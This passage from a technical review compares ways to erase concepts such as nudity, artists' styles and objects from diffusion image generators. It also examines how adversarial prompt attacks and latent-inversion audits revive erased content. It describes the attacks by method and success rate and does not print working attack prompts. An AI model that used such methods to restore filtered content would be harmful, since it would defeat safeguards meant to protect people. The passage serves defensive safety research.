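| ACE | 559 | 547 | 628 | 206 |

Training with adversarial noise gives the fewest failures for every method, and the short runs show that the gain doesn't come from training for less time. Human judges also found fewer failures each time. With Receler, the share of images in which they found nudity fell from 18.1 percent to 1.2 percent.

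The fourth column shows that Adaptive Noise Sampling left more failures than ordinary training on SD-Turbo for AGE, EAP and ACE. Shorter training may explain the results for AGE and EAP, but ACE had the same number of updates in both cases. The earlier paper reported a fall from 491 to 107 for ACE on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with the same eight candidates and two update images. The benefit of weighting random noise therefore seems to depend on the model.

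With one fixed seed per prompt, adversarial noise increased failures from 13 to 15 for AGE and from 12 to 14 for EAP. A difference of two images out of 200 is too small to establish any harm.

Komaei Koma and colleagues report improvements of 54.35 percent for nudity, 28.48 percent for styles and 15.14 percent for objects, an average of 32.66 percent. The figure for objects means little, because ordinary training already left at most 0.4 percent of images recognisable. The largest improvement for objects, with EAP, was from 0.38 to 0.20 percent, or about nine images in 5,000.

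For artistic styles, the average share of images in which a classifier recognised the erased style fell from 19.2 to 6.4 percent with Receler but only from 31.8 to 31.4 percent with EAP. Some styles were barely erased. After the adversarial version of ESD, for example, the classifier still recognised Monet's style in 78 percent of images generated from prompts that named him.

Komaei Koma and colleagues also ran the noise search on the finished models. It raised the average nudity score from 0.09 to 0.61 for ordinary ESD, and from 0.08 to 0.26 for the adversarial version. With Receler, the score after the search was 0.51 for ordinary training and 0.05 for the adversarial version. This is direct evidence of resistance to chosen noise, but the training used the same search, and a different one might find latents that this one misses.

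### Why ordinary noise may not cover inverted latents

Both noise methods use prompts that name the concept, in training and in their tests. They change how the model responds to difficult noise combined with the concept's name. Its response to the same noise with an empty prompt depends on the erasure loss they are paired with. ACE had the lowest return rate in the Adaptive Noise Sampling tests, but it pulls the empty-prompt prediction towards the concept, so its low return rate is weak evidence about recovery without a prompt.

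Inverted latents also differ from random ones in ways that standard checks can miss. Komaei Koma and colleagues cite earlier work in which inversion found latents that recovered erased concepts and were about as likely as ordinary noise. But the likelihood of a latent under a standard Gaussian depends only on its length:

$$\log p(z_T) = -\tfrac12\|z_T\|^2 + \text{constant}$$

Sorting the 16,384 numbers in a random latent from largest to smallest doesn't change its likelihood, but a random draw would practically never produce that order. Similarly, an inverted latent may have an ordinary length while the arrangement of its numbers still carries a faint trace of the source picture. Training on noise without such traces may not teach the model to handle them.

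The adversarial search does more than sample at random, but it stays close to its starting noise. On unmodified SD-Turbo, the latent after 50 updates still had a cosine similarity of 0.975 with the original draw, whereas two independent draws of this size have a similarity close to zero. The search therefore explores small neighbourhoods around ordinary noise, while inversion starts from a picture and can produce a latent far outside them.

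Training directly on inverted latents would need more than a new inner search. If we put an empty prompt into ESD's target, the two predictions in the bracket become identical and cancel:

$$\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,\varnothing) - \eta\,[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,\varnothing) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,\varnothing)] = \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,\varnothing)$$

The loss would then train the model to keep its original prediction, which lets the concept return. The outer problem needs a target defined without the concept's name, such as the edited counterparts in VisualErase. VisualErase already trains on noisy pictures of the concept with an empty prompt, but it adds random noise to them instead of searching for the latents that best revive the concept.

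Neither noise method includes an image condition, so the edited model could still generate the concept from a picture of it supplied through an adapter. To cover image prompts, the inner search would have to vary the picture or the vectors the adapter computes from it, and the outer step would have to train the model with that condition present. Another option is to leave the generator unchanged and train the image encoder adversarially.

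## Editing the attention layers that carry visual features

Deng and colleagues focus on which weights an erasure edits, whereas the noise searches change which inputs the erasure loss trains on. They argue that earlier robust methods fail their audit because those methods mainly change the text encoder or the cross-attention keys and values. These keys and values make up only 2.23 percent of the U-Net's weights in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 13.27 percent in SDXL, and the rest of the network can still complete a picture of the concept.

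Auditing-Aware Unlearning for Verifiable Concept Erasure (AVCE) edits self-attention, which has no direct text input, as well as cross-attention. It searches for embeddings that act like the concept, uses a formula to edit both kinds of attention, and then fine-tunes them briefly.

### From a search to an anchor

Let $c$ be the text embedding of the concept's name. The search looks for another embedding $c'$ that lies far from $c$ but produces nearly the same noise prediction in the unedited model. Leaving out the latent and timestep, which are the same throughout, it minimises

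$$\|\epsilon(c')-\epsilon(c)\|^2 + \mu\,\|\tilde\epsilon(c')-\epsilon(c)\|^2 - \tau\,\|c'-c\|$$

with $\mu = 0.3$ and $\tau = 0.5$. In the prediction $\tilde\epsilon$, the original embedding $c$ still determines where each image position directs its attention, and $c'$ supplies only the values found there. This term favours embeddings that carry the concept's visual content over those that merely redirect attention.

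Ten searches per concept start from $c$ plus random noise and run for 200 steps each. Deng and colleagues keep a result if its prediction error is less than half the error of an empty prompt. They then take the differences $\delta_k = c'_k - c$ and find the direction $u$ that best summarises them, which is the leading singular vector of the matrix they form. The anchor lies in that direction, as far out as the longest difference:

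$$c_{\text{anchor}} = c + \big(\max_k\|\delta_k\|\big)\,u$$

If two searches gave differences of $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$, then $u$ would be $(1, 0)$. Both differences have length 3.16, so the anchor would be $c + (3.16, 0)$.

In this example the searches roughly agree. If they had found unrelated directions, the anchor could lie far from all of them. Deng and colleagues call the anchor the weakest point in the neighbourhood, but they don't check that it makes the model draw the concept. The search also runs only once, before the edits, so it finds alternative embeddings that work on the original model. Adversarial training looks for inputs that still work after each update.

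### The cross-attention edit

Like UCE, AVCE calculates new cross-attention weights from a formula, but it uses the anchor in place of the concept's name. The formula is the exact solution of a least-squares problem. For an original weight matrix $W_0$, the new matrix $W$ minimises

$$\lambda\|W-W_0\|^2 + \sum_i\|W c_{\text{anchor},i} - g_i\odot v\|^2 + \frac{2}{M}\sum_m\|W\delta_m\|^2 + \sum_r\|(W-W_0)\,c_r\|^2$$

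The first term keeps the weights near their original values. The second moves the response to each concept's anchor towards $v$, the original response to an empty prompt. The third weakens the response along all $M$ differences that the searches found. The last term preserves the response to words $c_r$ from 50 neutral prompts.

An example with single numbers shows how these terms conflict. Let $W_0 = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, with an anchor of 1 and a target of 0.5. With only the first two terms, the new weight is $(0.1 \times 2 + 0.5)/(0.1 + 1)$, or 0.64. Adding a neutral word whose embedding is also 1 raises the weight to 1.29, because one weight can't both suppress and preserve the same input.

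The factor $g_i$ contains a number between 0 and 1 for each output channel, with higher values for channels that respond steadily to the concept and distinguish it from neutral content. Deng and colleagues intend this factor to limit the edit to those channels, but in their formula it scales only the target. Where $g_i$ is 0, the target is also 0, so the edit suppresses the channel's response to the anchor instead of leaving it unchanged.

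### Shrinking visual directions in self-attention

The self-attention edit needs a visual direction for each concept. AVCE runs the model on one noisy latent from the middle of the schedule, once with the concept's name and once with an empty prompt. It then averages the features entering each self-attention layer, giving more weight to positions where the cross-attention output differs more between the two runs. This gives a vector $h_i$ for each concept and layer. For $N$ concepts, the edit is

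$$\Sigma = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i h_i^\top, \qquad W^\star = W\,(I+\kappa\Sigma)^{-1}$$

It applies to the key and value weights of every self-attention layer.

For one concept and a vector $h$ of length 1, the matrix $I+\kappa\Sigma$ multiplies the part of a feature vector along $h$ by $1+\kappa$ and leaves the part perpendicular to $h$ unchanged. Its inverse therefore divides the part along $h$ by $1+\kappa$. With $\kappa = 9$, only a tenth of that part reaches the weights $W$.

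With ten concepts whose directions are all at right angles, the average in $\Sigma$ gives each one a tenth of the strength. Each now shrinks only to $1/(1+9/10)$, or about 0.53. For directions of equal length, the general factor is

$$\frac{1}{1+\kappa\|h\|^2/N}$$

To keep the same effect, $\kappa$ must grow in proportion to the number of concepts, so ten concepts would need $\kappa = 90$ to reach 0.10.

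Deng and colleagues give a single value, $\kappa = 1$, and mention no adjustment for the number of concepts. Their formula doesn't scale the vectors to unit length, so the strength of the edit depends on the size of each layer's features, which the paper doesn't report. With unit-length vectors, $\kappa = 1$ would shrink a single concept to 0.50 of its original size and each of ten concepts to only 0.91. In a layer with 640 features per position, entries of about 0.4 would give a squared length of roughly 100, and the fractions would be 0.01 for one concept and 0.09 for each of ten.

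Real directions probably overlap too, since pictures of different objects share many features. Suppose all ten concepts share a part that accounts for half of each vector's squared length. With unit vectors and $\kappa = 9$, the mostly shared direction shrinks to 0.17, but the directions that distinguish the concepts shrink only to 0.69. The edit therefore acts most strongly on what the concepts have in common, which other content may also share. ACE's correction instead removes shared features from its target.

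The shrinkage can't remove a feature from a position that already has it, because each attention layer adds its output to its input. It mainly limits how far the feature spreads to other positions.

### Fine-tuning one pathway at a time

Because the network is nonlinear, AVCE follows the two linear edits with 500 updates that alternate between cross-attention and self-attention. Let $\epsilon_\theta$ be the edited model, $\epsilon_{\theta^*}$ the frozen original, and $\epsilon_{\text{SA}}$ the edited model with its original cross-attention weights restored. Any difference between $\epsilon_{\text{SA}}$ and $\epsilon_{\theta^*}$ comes from self-attention.

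The cross-attention update minimises

$$\|\epsilon_\theta(c)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(\varnothing)\|^2 + 0.5\,\|\epsilon_\theta(c)-\epsilon_{\text{SA}}(c)\|^2$$

The first term moves the prediction for the concept's name towards the original empty-prompt prediction. Deng and colleagues say that the second term stops self-attention from compensating for cross-attention. But this term is smallest when the edited cross-attention behaves like the original, so it counteracts the erasure. The best compromise is two-thirds of the first target plus one-third of $\epsilon_{\text{SA}}(c)$. The two targets match only if self-attention has already removed the concept, so in practice the loss makes self-attention do more of the erasing.

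The self-attention update minimises

$$\|\epsilon_{\text{SA}}(c)-\epsilon_{\text{SA}}(\varnothing)\|^2 + 0.5\,\|\epsilon_{\text{SA}}(c_{\text{anchor}})-\epsilon_{\text{SA}}(\varnothing)\|^2$$

With the original cross-attention in place, the name and the anchor should have no more effect than an empty prompt. This requirement is demanding for text, but it doesn't constrain the empty-prompt prediction. If a noisy latent already shows a church, the loss can reach zero while the model completes the church with or without the name. Any protection against such a latent has to come from the shrinkage or from side effects of training.

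Both updates include a retention loss on neutral prompts, with a weight of 10. When AVCE erases several concepts at once, it samples concepts with a higher self-attention loss more often. If the gradients for two concepts conflict, AVCE removes the conflicting part.

On one Nvidia A100, the reported time for Stable Diffusion 1.5 rises only from 6.02 minutes for one concept to 6.74 minutes for 20. The 19 extra concepts would need 38,000 search steps, so the extra 43 seconds would leave about a millisecond per step. A pass through the U-Net takes longer than that, so the published times probably leave out the search.

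### Results on SDXL and Flux

Deng and colleagues erased ten object classes from SDXL at once, including church, parachute and golf ball. The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the erased objects, first with plain prompts and then under three prompt attacks. After successful erasure, CRS should be high and CCS low.

| Model | Plain prompt | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk | P4D | CRS | CCS | FID |
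|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.2 | 99.2 | 97.6 | 98.2 | – | – | 11.92 |
| ESD | 77.8 | 84.7 | 88.3 | 92.2 | 0.14 | 0.85 | 13.87 |
| MACE | 64.3 | 78.5 | 82.1 | 87.4 | 0.21 | 0.74 | 14.53 |
| AdvUnlearn | 69.3 | 69.7 | 75.6 | 81.3 | 0.26 | 0.69 | 15.39 |
| STEREO | 72.2 | 68.2 | 73.8 | 80.4 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 15.02 |
| AVCE | 8.2 | 14.5 | 16.7 | 17.2 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 14.87 |

AVCE clearly erases the ten objects better than these baselines, with a similar loss of image quality. The attack results are weaker evidence of robustness than the gap suggests, because the baselines mostly failed to erase the objects even without an attack. With STEREO, the objects were still recognisable in 72.2 percent of images from plain prompts, a higher rate than under the Ring-A-Bell attack.

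The table leaves out UCE and RECE, whose models collapsed, with FIDs of 37.42 and 35.68. Closed-form edits can interfere as they accumulate. In *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference*, RECE's interference exceeded the chart's range within the first ten of 100 celebrity erasures. AVCE avoids this accumulation by solving for all its concepts together.

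The other experiments give a similar picture. Attack ranges are percentages across the same three attacks.

| Experiment | AVCE, attacks | STEREO, attacks | AVCE, CRS | AVCE, CCS | Best baseline CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, nudity | 11.8–14.6 | 64.7–77.1 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| SDXL, five painters' styles | – | – | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Flux, ten objects | 15.2–18.6 | 79.5–87.4 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.63 |
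| Flux, nudity | 13.4–16.5 | 80.2–88.7 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.65 |

On SDXL, AVCE reduced nudity detections across 4,703 prompts from 694 to 77, while AdvUnlearn, the next best method, reduced them to 236. Of those 77 detections, 48 were armpits, bellies or feet. The baselines did much worse than in earlier work, even though this experiment erased only one concept. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against AdvUnlearn 72.4 percent of the time here, compared with 21.1 percent in AdvUnlearn's own tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Deng and colleagues used the official code with its recommended settings, which may not suit a larger model.

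For painters' styles, the CLIP score between images and prompts naming an erased artist fell from 31.48 to 24.37, while no baseline went below 29.38. But many of these prompts also name a subject, and losing the subject would lower the score too. The check on whether other content was preserved used everyday captions and did not test other painters' styles.

On Flux, recognition of the erased objects with plain prompts fell from 89.5 to 16.3 percent, but stayed above 75 percent with every baseline. FID rose from 11.05 to 13.92.

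### What the audit measures

The three attacks all search for prompts, so the audit provides AVCE's only evidence on recovery through images and latents. In the audit, the tester adds noise to a picture of the concept, up to 60 percent of the schedule, and the erased model denoises it with an empty prompt. This adapts a test by Sen Sharma and colleagues, who kept the concept's prompt throughout. Removing the prompt brings the test closer to the text-free tests that many other defences lack.

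Its scores are harder to interpret. Deng and colleagues' appendix describes CRS as the similarity between the output and the original picture of the concept. By that definition, AVCE's 0.82 would mean the concept had come back. But the paper treats a high score as success, so either its description or its numbers must be wrong. It also averages the scores over six guidance scales, although guidance has no effect when the prompt is empty.

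CCS is clearer, but it could drop if AVCE gives its pictures an unusual texture and the classifier relies on that instead of the object. The object classifier from the prompt tests could check the same pictures for churches and parachutes, and the resulting success rate would be better evidence than either score.

AVCE's design also targets this kind of audit, so a good score on it is less surprising than one on an unrelated probe would be. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that they used one audit and three prompt attacks. They did not test attacks adapted to the anchor or try to revive the concept by fine-tuning.

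The AVCE paper has no ablation, so it doesn't show whether the self-attention edit matters or separate the effect of the shrinkage from that of the fine-tuning. The closest evidence is the VisualErase ablation by Xiang and colleagues, in which training self-attention alone stopped TINA+. However, that training had an explicit target for the empty prompt, which AVCE lacks. Running AVCE with $\kappa = 0$, and then without the self-attention updates, would test this directly.

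### When text and image share their weights

AVCE's two pathways correspond to separate layers in a U-Net, but newer transformer generators have no such layers. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EraseAnything++* that Flux has no explicit cross-attention, which they blame for the traces of a concept that older erasure methods leave behind. Flux's earlier blocks still use separate weights for text and image. Single-stream models such as the 6-billion-parameter Z-Image Turbo put text and image tokens in one sequence and process them with the same query, key and value weights.

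With subscripts $I$ for image tokens and $T$ for text tokens, the attention scores in such a model form four blocks:

$$QK^\top = \begin{pmatrix} Q_I K_I^\top & Q_I K_T^\top \\ Q_T K_I^\top & Q_T K_T^\top \end{pmatrix}$$

The top-left block acts as self-attention and the top-right block as cross-attention. The softmax runs across each full row, so the more an image position attends to text, the less it attends to the rest of the image. In the bottom-left block, text tokens collect information from the image, so their features are no longer purely textual in later layers.

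Sharing the key and value weights creates two problems for AVCE. Shrinking a visual direction in these weights would also change any text token with a component along that direction. And the fine-tuning could not restore only the cross-attention weights, because self-attention uses the same weights.

Deng and colleagues don't explain how they divided the weights in Flux. Their low FID is surprising because *Uni-AdaVD* (2026), which tried to erase Snoopy from Flux, found that changing image features during generation, especially the values, could badly corrupt the picture or make its structure collapse. Changing only the text values removed Snoopy and preserved dogs and cats.

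Sharing weights makes the problem worse. Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Z-Erase*, found that ordinary fine-tuning of Z-Image's attention weights turned its output into noise, even when they trained only one layer. Training only the feed-forward layers had almost no effect on the concept.

Blanking the concept's word in the attention map is a simple alternative, but it is easy to bypass. With this method, nudity appeared in 21.8 percent of images without an attack and 82.8 percent under the Ring-A-Bell attack.

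Z-Erase therefore trains a LoRA, $\Delta W$, that acts only on text tokens:

$$H'_I = H_I W, \qquad H'_T = H_T\,(W+\Delta W)$$

Here $H$ contains the features entering the layer and $H'$ the resulting queries, keys or values. Image tokens still use the original weights. The loss adapts ESD's target to a model that predicts velocity instead of noise, and also penalizes attention to the concept's words. During training, the weight on the retention loss rises when that loss grows faster than a set tolerance and falls otherwise.

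On the same 4,703 prompts, Z-Erase cut nudity detections from 649 to 161, while FID rose only from 26.33 to 26.46. UCE, adapted with the same restriction to text tokens, left 157 detections but raised FID to 38.38. Z-Erase also worked on the single-stream model HunyuanImage-3.0, where detections fell from 628 to 145. Z-Erase takes about 35 minutes to train per concept, compared with 20 for ordinary fine-tuning.

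Its results are weaker elsewhere. For ten everyday objects on Z-Image, the erased object's score, which Jiang and colleagues call CLIP accuracy, fell only from 24.7 to 23.1. The strongest attack on nudity erasure succeeded 42.8 percent of the time, close to the 43.9 percent for the older method EraseAnything. To erase several concepts, Jiang and colleagues average their LoRAs, so with ten concepts each update has a tenth of its original strength. They show example pictures of multi-concept erasure but give no success rates.

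The restriction to text tokens keeps the generator working, but it also gives up direct edits to how the model processes visual features. The retention loss goes further and holds the empty-prompt prediction at its original value:

$$\|v_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)-v_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,\varnothing)\|^2$$

Here $v$ is the predicted velocity. Jiang and colleagues tested only text attacks. If this loss works as intended, denoising a partly noised picture of the concept with an empty prompt should give much the same result as it would with the unedited model.

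## Removing neurons and sparse features linked to a concept

AVCE and Z-Erase choose which attention layers or tokens to edit. Other methods look for individual units in the network that respond to a concept and switch them off. In principle, the erasure should not depend on the prompt, because these units are off for every input, including an inverted latent. But developers usually decide which units belong to the concept by comparing prompts.

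### ConceptPrune: cutting feed-forward weights

The small feed-forward networks between the U-Net's attention layers process each image position separately and have no text input of their own. Each network computes the values of many hidden units, which a weight matrix $W$ combines into the output. *ConceptPrune* (Chavhan, Li and Hospedales, 2024) erases concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.5 without training by setting some entries of $W$ to zero in all 16 of these networks.

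They start with pairs of prompts, such as "a cat in the style of Van Gogh" and "a cat", and run the model on both from the same starting noise. Let $\|H_j\|$ be the overall size of hidden unit $j$'s values across all prompts and image positions at one denoising step. The score of the weight that connects unit $j$ to output $i$ is

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\|H_j\|$$

ConceptPrune marks a weight for removal if its score with the concept prompts is among the top $k$ percent for output $i$ and higher than its score with the plain prompts. Chavhan and colleagues set $k$ to 2 for styles and objects and 1 for nudity. They repeat the comparison over roughly the first ten of 50 steps and zero every weight marked at any of those steps. This removes 1 to 3 percent of the entries in these matrices, or about 0.12 percent of the model's weights.

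The word "neuron" is imprecise here, because the method removes individual connections and a hidden unit can keep its others. Since $|W_{ij}|$ is the same in both scores, the second condition only requires unit $j$ to be more active with the concept, even slightly.

Suppose two weights equal 0.5. The first belongs to a unit whose size is 10.0 with Van Gogh and 9.9 without, so its scores are 5.0 and 4.95. The second belongs to a unit that responds only to Van Gogh, with a size of 1.0, so its scores are 0.5 and 0. If the cut-off for the top 2 percent is 2.0, ConceptPrune removes the first weight and keeps the second. Removing weights from general-purpose units like the first may be why erasing the English springer also removed a few related dog breeds.

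For nudity, the number of flagged images across the 4,703 standard prompts fell from 796 to 47. The table gives UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate in percent.

| Method | Nudity | Van Gogh | Parachute | Church | Tench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 76.1 | 32.0 | 54.0 | 60.0 | 36.0 |
| UCE | 93.2 | 94.0 | 43.0 | 68.0 | 22.0 |
| ConceptPrune | 64.8 | 2.0 | 34.0 | 22.2 | 10.4 |

ConceptPrune does best on every concept, but the attack still recovers nudity in almost two-thirds of cases. After ConceptPrune erases artistic styles, FID on everyday captions rises from 14.5 to 16.9, compared with 15.9 for ESD.

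The same procedure can swap one attribute for another. When Chavhan and colleagues removed the weights that respond more to "man" than to "woman", or the reverse, the gender of people in pictures of various professions changed in about 87 percent of cases. Sometimes the person disappeared.

### Learning a mask for Flux

ConceptPrune scores each weight once, without checking how its removal changes the picture. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models*, learn which neurons to remove by looking at the finished image. Let $F_\theta(z_T,c)$ be the image that the model produces from starting noise $z_T$ and prompt $c$ after all its steps. With $c_n$ as a neutral prompt, the loss is

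$$\|F_\theta(z_T,c)-F_{\theta^*}(z_T,\varnothing)\|^2+\beta\,\|F_\theta(z_T,c_n)-F_{\theta^*}(z_T,c_n)\|^2$$

The first term moves the image for the concept's prompt towards the original model's image for an empty prompt. The second is a retention loss, with $\beta = 0.01$. Training keeps the weights fixed and adjusts only a gate on each neuron. The gates can take values between 0 and 1 during training, and are then rounded to 0, which switches the neuron off, or 1, which leaves it unchanged.

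Zhang and colleagues pass the gradient back through every generation step. To save memory, they store only each step's output and recompute the rest when needed. They used FLUX.1-schnell, a 12-billion-parameter version of Flux that needs few steps, and trained for 400 updates on 20 concept prompts.

Which layers get gates makes a large difference. The table shows the percentage of images with nudity on ordinary test prompts, and FID.

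| Gated layers | Nudity | FID |
|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 64 | 40.4 |
| Attention | 34 | 43.4 |
| Feed-forward | 58 | 65.3 |
| Normalisation | 28 | 49.5 |
| Feed-forward and normalisation | 4 | 41.3 |

ConceptPrune edits feed-forward layers in a U-Net, but editing only those layers in Flux barely erases the concept and badly damages the images. Normalisation layers rescale features before the next computation, so a gate there can switch off a feature for everything that follows.

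The choice of training images matters almost as much. Zhang and colleagues kept only prompts whose images had similar backgrounds with and without the concept. Without this filter, nudity remained in 28 percent of images instead of 4 percent. When the backgrounds differ, the mask can lower the loss by removing neurons that generate scenery.

The masks also resisted adversarial prompts fairly well. On three Ring-A-Bell sets, nudity appeared in 12 to 19 percent of images, compared with 79 to 83 percent for the original model and 45 to 59 percent for ESD. With P4D, the rate fell from 47 to 19 percent. Small objects were harder to erase, and a detector still found guns, knives and drugs in 43 percent of images whose prompts named them.

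### Suppressing a sparse feature

One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so removing it can damage all of them. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these responses. Its encoder turns an activation $h$ into a long list of feature values $z$, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of learned directions:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

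Some versions replace ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, with a rule that keeps only the few largest values. Training rewards an accurate $\hat h$ and few active features.

Take an activation of just two numbers, $h = (2.2,\,2.0)$, and an autoencoder with three features and no decoder bias. The first feature stands for a person and has direction $(1, 0)$. The second stands for a forest, with direction $(0, 1)$, and the third for nudity, with direction $(0.6,\,0.8)$. Suppose the encoder returns $z = (1.0,\,0.5,\,2.0)$. The decoder then gives

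$$1.0\,(1,0)+0.5\,(0,1)+2.0\,(0.6,\,0.8) = (2.2,\,2.1)$$

The error, which is the true activation minus this reconstruction, is $(0,\,-0.1)$. Setting the nudity feature to zero leaves $(1.0,\,0.5)$, and adding back the error gives $(1.0,\,0.4)$. The network continues from this activation, with the person and the forest still present.

Nobody labels the features in advance, so the developer has to find the one for nudity. A common method compares average feature values on prompts with and without the concept. If the averages are $(1.0,\,0.5,\,2.0)$ with it and $(1.0,\,0.5,\,0.1)$ without it, the third feature accounts for 57 percent of the total with the concept and 6 percent without it, and its relevance score is the difference, 0.51. The other two features score below zero because their shares shrink when the third feature's value rises.

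SAeUron (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) trains sparse autoencoders on activations from a frozen U-Net, selects features by a score of this kind and suppresses them while the model generates an image. *Concept Acupuncturist* found that the extra module increased generation time on SDXL-Turbo by 73 percent.

A concept can also split across many features, which makes it easy to miss some. *SAEmnesia* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) trains the autoencoder with concept labels so that each concept has a single feature. An earlier version (2025) improves unlearning accuracy by 28.4 percent when removing nine objects in sequence.

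### Concept Acupuncturist: training the correction into the model

*Concept Acupuncturist* uses the autoencoder only to make training targets, so the finished generator has no extra module. It works mainly on SDXL-Turbo, for which public autoencoders exist at four U-Net blocks. The method scores every feature in all four blocks, chooses the block with the highest-scoring feature, and selects the features in that block that score at least a fifth of that top score.

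It then multiplies the top feature by a negative number $a$. Each other selected feature gets the same multiplier, reduced in proportion to its score. For nudity $a = -8$, so the value of 2.0 in the example would become $-16$, and the decoded activation would be

$$(1.0,\,0.5)-16\,(0.6,\,0.8) = (-8.6,\,-12.3)$$

An encoder with ReLU never returns a negative value, so the decoder never received one in training. The edited activation is far from any the model would normally produce. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that sparse features are good for locating a concept but that editing them directly can cause visual artefacts. An edit this large could well cause them.

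The corrected activation becomes the target for fine-tuning the chosen block. Training minimises $\|f_\theta(x)-y\|^2$ on concept prompts, where $f_\theta$ is the block, $x$ is a stored input to it, and $y$ is the target output. A second term of the same form uses unmodified outputs as targets to protect other content. Because the inputs and outputs are stored in advance, the rest of the generator does not have to run during training. Training takes 11 minutes instead of 21.

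Some concepts are easier to remove this way than others. Suppressing a single feature removed nudity, while suppressing any one of the five most active features failed to remove a church. Parachutes were even harder to remove and remained in more than half of the images after erasure. *Concept Acupuncturist* suggests that the autoencoder had not separated them cleanly. After nudity was erased, the model sometimes left out the whole person, since the method has no replacement such as "clothed" to steer towards.

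#### The most robust method and its cost

The paper compares its method with four others on SDXL-Turbo at four steps. In the table below, the first column gives the percentage of images from ordinary prompts that still show the erased concept, averaged over nudity, Van Gogh, churches and parachutes. The second gives attack success for nudity over three prompt sets, and the third gives UnlearnDiffAtk's success over all four concepts. FID is probably measured against the original model's own images, since the original model has no FID and an almost unchanged ESD model scored 0.69 in the one-step test.

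| Method | Ordinary prompts | Nudity attacks | UnlearnDiffAtk | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.5 | 30.6 | 31.1 | – |
| ESD | 71.8 | 27.3 | 31.3 | 37.5 |
| UCE | 68.3 | 25.5 | 17.9 | 25.0 |
| SAeUron | 77.1 | 11.4 | 25.0 | 27.8 |
| ConceptPrune | 55.0 | 2.8 | 8.3 | 37.4 |
| *Concept Acupuncturist* | 30.9 | 8.6 | 12.9 | 30.5 |

ConceptPrune has the lowest attack success, and *Concept Acupuncturist* calls it the most robust, but it changes other images more than every other method here except ESD. On the 30-step model SDXL, its average FID was 197.3, compared with 43.4 for *Concept Acupuncturist*, which suggests that its images were badly degraded.

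UnlearnDiffAtk is a poor test of robustness here because its prompts produced churches less often than ordinary prompts did. The unedited model generated churches in 99.2 percent of images from ordinary prompts but only 44.3 percent of those from UnlearnDiffAtk prompts. After ConceptPrune, the figures were 78.4 and 15.9 percent. *Concept Acupuncturist* notes that these adversarial prompts transfer badly between models, which would explain the result. UnlearnDiffAtk revived nudity 1.35 percent of the time in these tests, compared with 64.8 percent in the original ConceptPrune experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

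In a competing group's tests, SAeUron's results depended heavily on the generator. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it left the concept in only 2.6 percent of images but severely degraded image quality, with an FID of 266.8. On SDXL-Turbo, it preserved image quality but mostly failed to erase the concept. The suppression strength probably needs separate tuning for each model.

*Concept Acupuncturist* also offers two scores based on internal features. One measures whether the 20 most active features change on concept prompts and stay the same on others. A perfect edit scores 1, while ConceptPrune averages 0.58 and *Concept Acupuncturist* 0.90. The paper acknowledges that such scores may favour methods based on sparse autoencoders.

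Erasing two concepts is easy when they belong to different blocks. Combining the edited blocks for nudity and Van Gogh left both erasures as effective as before. Churches and parachutes share a block, so the edits had to be made one after the other, and the success rate for churches fell from 80 to 64 percent.

### A transcoder in place of the text layer

Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, move the intervention to where text enters the generator. Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux and Infinity all have a layer that converts the text encoder's output into the form the rest of the model uses. (Infinity is autoregressive: it predicts an image piece by piece instead of denoising it.) Their method, BLOCK, replaces this layer with a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to reproduce the layer's output instead of its input.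 Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux have a second layer that takes in a summary of the whole prompt, and BLOCK replaces that layer as well.

The transcoder has 16 times as many features as the layer has inputs, and it keeps the 32 largest values for each word or part of a word, called a token. To erase a concept, BLOCK takes all 32 features that are active for each of the concept's tokens and pairs them with the 32 that are active for an empty token. It then rewrites the decoder so that the concept's features produce the empty token's output. If feature $i$ has value $z_i$ for the concept, and its partner $j$ has value $z'_j$ for the empty token, the new decoder direction is

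$$d_i^{\text{new}} = \frac{z'_j}{z_i}\,d_j$$

With $z_i = 2.0$ and $z'_j = 1.0$, the new direction is half of $d_j$. When the concept's token activates the feature at 2.0, the output is exactly $d_j$, which matches the empty token's contribution.

This step doesn't compare against other words, so erasing "cat" also alters "dog" if both activate some of the same features. The match is also exact only at the measured value. A different prompt that activates the feature at 3.0 would get $1.5\,d_j$.

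Kumar and colleagues report the share of images in which a classifier does not find the erased concept. This makes the results for styles look better than they are, because the classifier often fails to recognise a style even in the original model's images. The table converts their figures into recognition rates, in percent.

| Model | Style: original | UCE | BLOCK | Object: original | UCE | BLOCK |
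|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 62.1 | 38.2 | 30.4 | 94.3 | 15.6 | 32.0 |
| Flux | 31.8 | 32.6 | 11.4 | 95.3 | 12.6 | 6.8 |
| Infinity-2B | 38.8 | 31.4 | 13.2 | 95.6 | 27.5 | 8.8 |
| Infinity-8B | 63.2 | 23.3 | 14.6 | 96.4 | 24.7 | 9.8 |

BLOCK erased more than UCE in every case except objects on Stable Diffusion 3.5, where BLOCK left about a third recognisable. On Flux, UCE did not remove styles at all. Styles that should have been kept were recognised in 67.3 percent of BLOCK's images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, slightly more than in the original model's images, so differences of a few points mean little.

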